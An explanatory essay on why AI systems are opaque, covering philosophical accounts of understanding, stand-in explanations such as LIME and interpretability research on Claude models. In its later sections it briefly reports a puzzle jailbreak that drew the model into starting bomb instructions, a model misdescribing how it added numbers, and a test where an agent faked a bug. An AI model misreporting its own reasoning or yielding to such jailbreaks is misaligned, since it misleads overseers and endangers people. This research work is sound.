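# What it means for humans to understand AI systems they cannot fully explain

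## What is known about an AI system that nobody can fully explain?

Most AI systems that people now use, including chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. Engineers convert text, pictures or loan applications into numbers for the network, then convert the results back into words, images or a score. The people who build such a network can read every number in it and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does. Philosophers of science call this opacity, and it is commonly known as the black box problem.

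### How a network gets its weights

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. It then applies a simple operation, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The weights (a term that usually includes the biases) normally stay fixed after training. The numbers that the neurons compute are called activations, and they vary with the input.

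Developers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. They begin with more or less random weights and a large stock of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output they want. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes the aim as driving the network's function towards a target function, of which the developers have only noisy, approximate examples. A program runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce it. It then makes all those changes and repeats the process with the next examples. For a language model, the examples come from ordinary text. The input is a passage, and the wanted output is the word or word fragment that comes next.

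This goes on for a very large number of rounds. Kang notes in lecture slides that such procedures end with an error that is low enough but not guaranteed to be the lowest possible, so the final weights are one workable set among many. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2024) grants that, from a certain point of view, the network is just a function with adjustable parameters, and "learning" is just the repeated fitting of those parameters to data.

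The training examples specify only what the network should output, and nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute. Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the opacity of these systems to what developers leave to training. Developers choose the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but training sets the weights, so developers do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. This is also why the method is so useful, since training can find solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

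The makers of a network have its code, its training method, every weight, and every activation for any input they run. They usually cannot say why these weights produce this behaviour, what the network learned from its data, or on which inputs it will fail. Zednik observes that developers with full access to the weights are often the first to ask for further explanation. Outsiders may know much less because companies keep weights and data secret, but that is a separate problem, which publication would solve. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets such secrecy aside to examine the opacity that skilled people face even with full access.

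### A network small enough to explain

A staircase lamp has one switch at the top and one at the bottom. It is on when exactly one switch is up, and off when both are up or both are down. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or".

Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is on. A network that connects inputs directly to its output cannot compute this by adding up weighted inputs. If it gives 0 for no switches and 1 for either switch alone, it must give 2 for both, when the right answer is 0. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams remark in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that researchers understand these direct networks rather well, and that such networks have no internal representation.

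Two neurons in the middle and one at the output are enough, and Kang gives a set of weights that works. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Both middle neurons add the two inputs with a weight of 1, one of them has a bias of −1, and both replace a negative sum by zero. The output neuron takes the activation of one and subtracts twice the activation of the other:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

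h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For these inputs, h₁ counts how many switches are up, and h₂ is above zero only when both are. The output equals the count unless both switches are up, in which case the subtraction reduces it to zero.

With this explanation, a reader can also predict what the network will do in cases that are not in the table. Changing the −2 to −1 keeps the lamp on when both switches are up, because 2 − 1 = 1, so the network now computes plain "or". An input that no switch can have, such as x₁ = 3 with x₂ = 0, gives 3 − 4 = −1, which doesn't correspond to any state of the lamp.

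Nine numbers define this network, including two biases that are zero. Even here, the meaning can't be found in any single number. Doubling all the weights and biases that feed the middle neurons and halving the two weights that lead out of them leaves every output unchanged. The words that explained the network, "count" and "both", came from a person who looked at the numbers and worked out what they did together.

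Instead of nine numbers, current networks can have up to "hundreds of billions of free parameters", according to Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. At one weight per second, a person would need more than three thousand years to read a hundred billion of them. A bigger problem, which Zednik points out, is that the weights interact nonlinearly. The effect of changing one depends on the values of many others, so knowing each value separately tells a person almost nothing about how the network turns an input into an output. Zednik adds that many deep networks represent abstract properties of their data in patterns that do not map neatly onto single weights. Interpretability researchers look for such patterns, with partial success so far.

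Size explains only part of this difficulty. Boge notes that even in rather small networks, which a person could inspect in full, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute. A reader given the nine numbers above without the commentary would have needed a few minutes to see what the units contributed.

### Opacity, and for whom

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps or parts that matter for knowing why it gave its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because no individual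 or group could in practice reproduce or follow the computation. He saw this as part of a wider "anthropocentric predicament" in which people have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

Essential opacity is not necessarily permanent. Zednik reads the impossibility as a practical one that depends on limits of time, money and computing power, so better techniques could reduce the opacity. Humphreys allowed that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that people can now only simulate, the opacity in those cases would disappear. Boge and Paul Grünke have added a further grade, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements nobody at all can know.

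Others have suggested changes to the definition. Humphreys attributes opacity partly to speed, but Creel replies that speed cannot be what matters. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet a person can go through it afterwards. The lamp network would run in far less than a thousandth of a second, and it is not opaque. Another problem is that if the word "all" is taken strictly, one missing element makes a process opaque, and then almost everything is opaque. Iñaki San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits better with how engineers talk about their systems.

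Human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way that AI systems are opaque to people, as Schliesser (2026) points out in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*. States are often opaque too, because a ruler who cannot survey a whole population sets up a bureaucracy to do it, and then cannot survey the bureaucracy.

The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "relevant". Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process and that people can disagree about it. For example, one mathematician may consider a step in a proof part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. He also borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, nobody could find temperature or turbulence in the resulting data without already knowing what to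 look for. A complete record of a network's activations presents the same problem, so access to every weight does not guarantee that someone knows the relevant elements. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant to someone if that person can cite it to explain the output or another element of the process. By that standard, the weights are not relevant for many people and many purposes.

His example is a bank that uses a trained system to estimate the risk of a loan. The teller who enters the data has to know that a date of birth goes in as year, month and day. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An applicant wants to know which facts about her counted against her. A regulator has to find out whether the system has linked a foreign place of birth with high risk, and if it has, an engineer needs to know which variables inside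 the system to change. The answer that helps the applicant ("your income was too low") would not help the engineer repair the system, and a printout of the weights would be useless to the applicant.

A person's purpose can reverse the usual ranking of systems by transparency. Computer scientists tend to treat a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, as transparent and a deep network as opaque. Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will probably find both equally opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism. They also say that scholars in the computational neuroscience of vision regard deep networks as more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because the networks show how something built roughly like a brain could perform the task.

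Opacity depends on the person and the purpose, but once those are fixed, what the person is missing is a matter of fact rather than taste. An important difference between the cases is that somebody else at the bank could tell the teller what he is missing, whereas the engineer may be missing something that nobody knows.

### Not knowing what the system has learned

So far, opacity has mostly meant not knowing how a system computes. Boge argues that AI adds another dimension, which is not knowing what the system has extracted from its data.

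An old story, which Zednik retells and thinks is probably apocryphal, shows the difference. A network learns to distinguish photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy tanks accurately, but only because the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. The network was sorting the photographs by weather. Someone could have discovered this by testing the network on new photographs, without looking at its weights, whereas an engineer who followed every multiplication could have missed it.

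Boge's own example is a real experiment in which the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network to classify particle-collision data by whether it came from a known or a new particle. When they statistically removed the information about certain quantities from the data, such as the masses of short-lived particles that appear partway through a decay, the network failed. Boge concludes that the network must have discovered those quantities by itself, since nobody had supplied them.

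The experiment shows that the network depended on that information, but not whether anything inside it amounts to a notion of mass. The physicists could also erase only quantities they already knew how to calculate, so the method cannot test whether a network relies on a regularity that physics has not identified.

### Three things one may want to understand

A person who wants to understand an AI system may want to explain a single output, explain the whole system, or use the system to learn about the world. An answer about one of these may not explain the others.

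Explaining a single output means explaining why this applicant got 0.794, or why the lamp is off now. This requires what Creel calls run transparency, which is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with a particular input and on particular hardware. The explanation can be brief even if the system is enormous, but it may hold only for that case. A regulator cannot learn how the system treats the next thousand applicants from a true account of why the bank refused one.

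Understanding the whole system means knowing what it does across its inputs, including inputs it has not yet received, and how it does it. Creel splits this into knowing which algorithm the system carries out and knowing how the code carries it out. A few sentences were enough to explain the whole lamp network, but nobody can give a comparable explanation of a large language model. This is usually what people mean when they say that nobody understands these systems.

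Scientists often want to understand the world, and care about the AI system only as an instrument. Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity, which concerns the system's structure and functioning, from link opacity, which arises when a system used to model a phenomenon conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind it. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Experiments had established roughly 300,000 protein structures, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million, but why a protein folds as it does remains an open question.

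Full knowledge of a system would not by itself close that kind of gap. A person who understands the lamp network completely can predict what the lamp will do for any position of the switches, but still knows nothing about the wiring in the wall.

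## What does it take to understand something?

A person can know all nine numbers in the lamp network without understanding it. Philosophers describe such cases by separating knowledge, explanation and understanding.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) describes a man who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, but has never thought about it further. The man knows why the Earth is warming, but Páez denies that he understands it, because he has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out that a theory can properly be called an explanation, whereas understanding needs a person who understands.

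Philosophers also agree that understanding comes in degrees. They disagree about whether it requires a correct explanation, a skill, or something looser, and this matters for many people who work with AI. Suppose a woman runs an insurance company's chatbot. After two years she can predict which questions it will get wrong and knows which changes to its instructions will fix the errors, but she has no idea how it works inside. Does she understand the chatbot?

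### Having a correct explanation

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), uses the term "simple view" for the claim that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. On this view, having an explanation is not enough, because the explanation must be correct and the person must grasp it.

A student may know from a reliable teacher that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If she cannot see how the derivation works, she knows every statement in the explanation but doesn't understand Kepler's laws. In 2013, Strevens left open what it means to grasp something. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognize instances of it. On this account, an engineer who correctly repeats that a network responds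 to sarcasm, but who never notices sarcasm, doesn't grasp what the network responds to.

Strevens says that understanding something requires a correct explanation of it. For example, some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this story and feel that it makes sense of the canyon, but in his view they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is wrong.

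Kareem Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, also ties understanding to correct explanations, but says more about degrees of understanding. Most things have many correct explanations, which connect with one another, and a person understands something better the more completely she grasps them. How much she must grasp to count as understanding it depends on the context. Khalifa's own understanding of why his car moves is little more than knowing how to press the gas pedal. People can truly say that he understands why it moves when he is on the road, but not when he is in a repair shop.

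The chatbot operator is in much the same position. If she adds an instruction to quote the policy number and the answers improve, she has a correct explanation of the improvement, since the answers would not have improved without the instruction. But she has no explanation of why the instruction works. She also cannot put everything she has learned into words, though for Strevens that does not by itself rule out understanding. He thinks that someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may grasp an explanation of their apparent backward motion without being able to state it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* sets a stricter standard for science, where people have to make their knowledge explicit and communicate it.

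### Being able to use a theory

Henk de Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding phenomena consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible for this, but need not be true. Intelligibility is the value scientists attach to the qualities that help them use a theory, such as simplicity or being easy to visualize.

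De Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, says a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book). For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see, without calculating, that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills, and de Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories are intelligible can change over time.

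A full list of a large network's weights would fail this test as a theory of the network. No theory could be more accurate, but nobody can see what follows from the list without doing the whole calculation.

The operator can predict, but de Regt also requires a theory, and remembering past failures does not amount to having a theory. Suppose, though, that she has concluded that the chatbot gives too much weight to whatever comes last in its instructions, and can use this to foresee failures she has never seen. De Regt accepts that psychology and sociology provide understanding with only loose theoretical principles, so a principle like hers might be enough.

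The review objects that this may be too permissive. A just-so story, made up after the event to fit the facts, can be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. This is a risk for the operator, because it is easy to invent a reason for a chatbot's mistake once it has happened. Her principle deserves more credit if she used it to predict the mistake.

Strevens has a different objection to accounts based on ability. Many people understand the tides, but few could construct the explanation from gravitational physics. Being able to do so is strong evidence of understanding, but he does not think it is required. He does grant that understanding a *theory* means being able to explain things with it. A historian can therefore understand the old theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, even though the chemists who believed it did not understand burning.

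### Understanding by means of falsehoods

If understanding requires a correct explanation, much of science looks like a problem, because many of its best explanations contain statements that scientists know to be false. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another, though no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it corrects for the molecules' size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) in a 25-liter vessel, the two formulas give pressures within half a percent of each other. For the same gas in half a liter, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and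 the van der Waals equation about 39.

Catherine Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". They diverge from the facts but are true enough for their purpose, and they reveal some features that the model shares with the facts. *Models in Scientific Understanding* (Elgin, 2018) defines understanding a topic as endorsing, on reflection, a connected network of commitments about it. The network as a whole must rest on fact, respond to evidence and support nontrivial inferences, but individual commitments in it may be false.

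Strevens replies that an idealized model is correct once people interpret it properly. When physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, they are claiming that attraction makes no difference to the behavior they want to explain, and this claim can be true. Angela Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that the falsehood itself helps people understand. A simple game can show how cooperation benefits both bacteria and governments, but only if the model assumes that successful strategies simply spread. If biologists add the real genetics, they describe the bacteria more accurately but lose the pattern that bacteria share with governments. Potochnik notes that both camps value idealizations and demand some kind of accuracy, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

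According to Elgin, the operator may have some understanding of the chatbot even if she says that long letters "confuse" it, which may be literally false. Her understanding depends on whether her ideas about the chatbot are coherent, whether she can infer something new from them, and whether she gives them up when the evidence goes against them. The creationists' account of the flood does not count as understanding, because no facts support it.

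### Understanding as the aim of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to explain the outputs of opaque systems. Páez argues that it should aim at understanding rather than explanations in the traditional sense. Traditional explanations have to be true, and he holds that nobody can trace a particular output of a deep network through its layers well enough to give one. Doctors and parole officers, who are not computer scientists, also need something that fits their own knowledge and purposes. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions so that passengers can follow it, but it has to get the lines and stations right. Páez thinks a simplified model of an AI system could work the same way, provided its makers are open about its limits.

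He goes too far in calling a true explanation impossible in principle. He points out that training involves randomness, but a trained network has definite weights, and the lamp network has a complete and true explanation. His argument is more persuasive as a claim about what people can do with large networks now.

Páez also insists that people cannot understand a decision without some understanding of the system that made it. Someone who only tries inputs and watches the outputs gets what he calls functional understanding. Their generalizations rest on few cases and may fail when new data differ from the old. The chatbot operator has this kind of understanding, and Páez compares relying on it to trusting an oracle.

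Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees that understanding should come first but keeps the word "explanation". He takes an explanation to be information about causal patterns, which are regular ways that a change in one thing changes another. A person understands why something happened if she accepts such information and can use it. An AI system is explainable to someone if it comes with a method whose output enables that person to understand why the system made its decision. Explainability in this sense depends on the person, as opacity does.

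Fleisher credits the operator with more understanding than Páez does. On Fleisher's account, the operator understands why some of the answers come out as they do, because she changes an instruction, sees the answers change and uses what she has learned. The causal patterns she finds are real, even though none of them describe what happens inside the system.

### The case against stand-ins

The two philosophers also differ over LIME, a popular method of post hoc explanation that explains one output at a time. To explain why a network turned down a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, perhaps with a higher salary in one and a smaller debt in another, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports which facts have the largest weights in the sum.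 This sum approximates how the network treats applications similar to the original.

LIME has exposed real faults in models. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier relied on patches of snow, which happened to appear in the training photographs of wolves.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to explaining a network with a second model. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a stand-in that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A stand-in that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong cannot trust any particular explanation.

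Agreement does not guarantee a true explanation either. Most systems that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions while giving a false account of how the system reached them. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race.

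Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a photograph that a network relied on, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they don't show why the network would choose one label over the other. She suggests calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions", and for important decisions she prefers models that people can read directly.

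### Three rules for a loan

An invented example shows how much a high rate of agreement can hide. A bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and an analyst looks for a few rules that reproduce its outputs for 100 past applicants. She settles on these:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

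The rules and the network agree on 94 of the 100 applicants; both approve 64 and refuse 30. The rules approve the other six, but the network refuses them.

Nobody at the bank knows what the network's output depends on, but the reader can know because the example is invented. The network outputs a refusal if the applicant's debts exceed 40 percent of income, if the applicant was overdrawn for more than 60 days in the past year, or if the applicant's credit record is shorter than a year. Missed payments have no effect on the output. But among these 100 people, those who missed a payment are exactly those who were overdrawn for more than 60 days, so the analyst's first rule gives the same result as the network for all of them.

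| Applicant | What if ... | Outcome under the rules | Outcome from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, debts at 45% of income | her debts were 35% of income? | Approved | Approved |
| Ben, one missed payment, 70 days overdrawn | he had made the payment but been overdrawn just as long? | Approved | Refused |
| Dara, credit record of eight months, few debts | her record were six months longer? | Approved, as before | Approved instead of refused |

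Anna gets a correct answer from the rules, and she can act on it. Ben is one of the 94 on whom the rules and the network agree, but the advice he gets from the rules is wrong. If he makes every payment next year and is still overdrawn for 70 days, the bank will turn him down again. Dara gets no reason, because according to the rules she should have her loan.

The 36 people the bank refused are the most likely to want an explanation. Suppose 18 of them had high debts, as Anna did, and 12 were in Ben's position. The other six are Dara and the five people like her. Although the stand-in agrees with the network 94 percent of the time, it gives a true reason to only half of the people refused.

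The six disagreements are also exactly the applicants with short credit records, many of whom may have recently moved from abroad. A regulator who reads only the three rules will think that the bank treats newcomers like everyone else, when it has refused every one of them. An analyst who allows herself only three rules will tend to miss a small group like this, because rules that cover larger groups add more agreement.

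The bank can find the six by comparing the two sets of outcomes, but this will never reveal the mistake about Ben and the 11 others like him. To find that mistake, someone has to change one fact about an applicant, keep the rest the same and run the network again.

### The reply from idealization

Fleisher accepts that stand-ins compute something different from the original and match it imperfectly, but he argues that they can still provide significant understanding. The ideal gas law has both defects as an account of real gases, yet students who learn it understand gases better. A stand-in can help in the same ways, because it is simple enough to follow, marks some factors as unimportant by leaving them out, and draws attention to the pattern people care about.

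In the loan example, this defense works for only some of the rules' errors. If one reads the stand-in as Strevens reads the gas law, leaving out the credit record amounts to claiming that its length makes no difference. That is a fair idealization for the 94 people with longer records, because a few more months would change nothing for them, but it is a mistake for Dara and the other five. The rule about missed payments is not an idealization for anyone, because it treats missed payments as a cause when they have no effect on the network.

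LIME would probably do better than the analyst's rules here, because some of its altered copies of Ben's application would remove the missed payment but keep the same overdraft, and the network would still refuse them. Rudin's example about race is therefore a stronger objection to stand-ins fitted to past cases than to methods that test altered ones. Páez would still say that such tests cover only a narrow range of cases. Fleisher replies that applicants need to know about small changes near the actual case, since those are the changes they can make. He admits that LIME and similar methods often give different results about which facts mattered for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far.

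Rudin is right that a stand-in must be wrong somewhere. The ideal gas law is too, but people can work with it because they know where it fails. A physicist working with carbon dioxide at high pressure, for example, switches to a better equation. The bank's analyst knows that her rules fail for six people in 100, but she can't tell which applicants shouldn't rely on the rules unless she looks into who those six are and tests the reasons behind the other refusals.

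## How much of today's AI models has been explained?

The bank's analyst tried to explain a network by imitating it from outside. Interpretability researchers can also examine the activations inside a network and change them to see how the output changes. They have explained some very small networks more or less completely this way. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, they have explained some outputs and parts of some mechanisms, but never a whole model.

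The fullest explanations are of networks that do only one thing. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) takes apart a network that does modular addition, which is addition on a dial. The network turns each number into a rotation. On a dial with ten marks, 5 is a turn of 180 degrees and 7 is a turn of 252 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That lands on mark 2, so 5 + 7 = 2 on this dial.

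Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out the algorithms a small network uses to add six-digit numbers. They then copied its weights into a larger network, trained it mostly on subtraction, and found that it used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

### Finding features and testing them

The neurons of a large language model are much harder to label, because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that they can interpret as representing something.

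In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do using 30 million artificial units, only a few of which are active at once. These units often have narrower meanings than neurons do. To label one, the researchers read passages that activate it, and if the passages are about Texas, they label it "Texas".

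This second network is a stand-in, so by Rudin's argument it must be wrong somewhere. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues measure the gap between the stand-in and the real model and add it back as an extra term. Nobody can interpret this term, but it shows roughly how much their account leaves out. They also test what they learn from the stand-in on the real model.

One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers record which features are active and calculate how strongly each one raises or lowers later features and the output. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram they call an attribution graph. In this graph, "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the output "Austin".

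If the graph is right, changing the Texas step should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and switched on "California" features, which they found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But the graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorized shortcut alongside the two steps.

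This explains one output better than the three loan rules did, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and watched the result. Such tests still have weaknesses. The design of the test guarantees that some effects on features in the middle of the model will match the prediction, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final output. Some changes also have to be unnaturally large. To make the model produce a synonym instead of an antonym in one experiment, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

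### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add the last digits, carry the 1 if necessary, and then add the tens. To find out how the model adds, the researchers gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model outputs 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

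The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add separately, by whatever method training happened to produce.

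The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This result describes part of a mechanism that works across many inputs. Before the model can add anything here, it has to determine that a journal reference calls for addition, and the researchers do not yet know how it does that.

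### How often the method works

These examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues have the rough impression that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in the successful cases, they say they have found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One large gap is attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. The method copies from the real model which words draw on which, but doesn't explain why they do. In one test, a puzzle got the model to spell out the word "bomb" and start giving instructions before it refused. The graph showed which features produced the words, but not why the features for refusing had stayed inactive. The researchers guessed that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. They found that switching on a "make a bomb" feature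 earlier in the text could make the model refuse at once.

It can also be hard to tell whether a mechanism is absent or the method has missed it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a line that must rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the line begins. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have prepared a rhyme, or the stand-in may have no feature for the word. There is good evidence that the features matter where they exist, because when the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

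### Reading words in the middle layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied newer Claude models with a simpler tool that does not trace every step. It identifies which words the activations in the middle of a model make it likely to output, either next or later.

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of activations for each word or word fragment, and every layer adds to the list. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for each word in the vocabulary. To read the list earlier, the researchers measured how a small change to each number in a middle layer would change the numbers at the end. In the lamp network, for example, a small increase in h₂ can lower y by twice as much. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, and the researchers call their tool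 the Jacobian lens. They averaged the tables over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(end) / ∂h(middle)

Here h(middle) is the list of activations at one layer, and h(end) is the list after the last layer, for the same word or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying h(middle) by J and then applying the usual final calculation gives a ranking of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared on this list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the output changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation moved through the layers.

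The researchers repeated the swap on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The output changed to the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Changing "France" to "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected. But across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

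J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a small number of these word patterns, usually 25 at most. It never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a model's activations, yet it has a large effect on reasoning. On 90 questions, the researchers split the pattern for each middle step into the part inside J-space and the much larger remainder, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected new answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting J-space, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent.

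Some tasks don't depend on J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

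The lens works on any input, so it provides information about the whole model but does not fully explain it. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how concepts get into J-space, and they cannot make sense of some of the lists of words. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that have no single-word name.

### What the workspace theory adds

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialized processes in the brain run without a person's awareness. People become aware of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues think J-space plays a similar role in language models. J-space holds only a small part of what a model computes, but the model can report what is there and use it for many tasks.

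The measurements do not depend on this theory. Part of the match also follows from the lens's design, because it is built to find patterns that affect a model's output, which includes its reports. It was less predictable that the same patterns would carry reasoning steps that do not appear in the output.

The theory is more useful when it predicts something new. If a model reasons with words it is ready to output, training it to say different things when interrupted during a task should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and the model had to report on the agent's progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns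 for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement.

The comparison with the brain is looser. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back to earlier areas, but a language model has no such loops while it computes a single word. The researchers also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialized processes. They take no position on whether language models have experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not settle the question.

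Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the study, but it can't replace an independent repetition of the main experiments.

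### When a model explains itself

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, though asking for one would be easier than searching its activations. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described a correct method, but not the one it had used.

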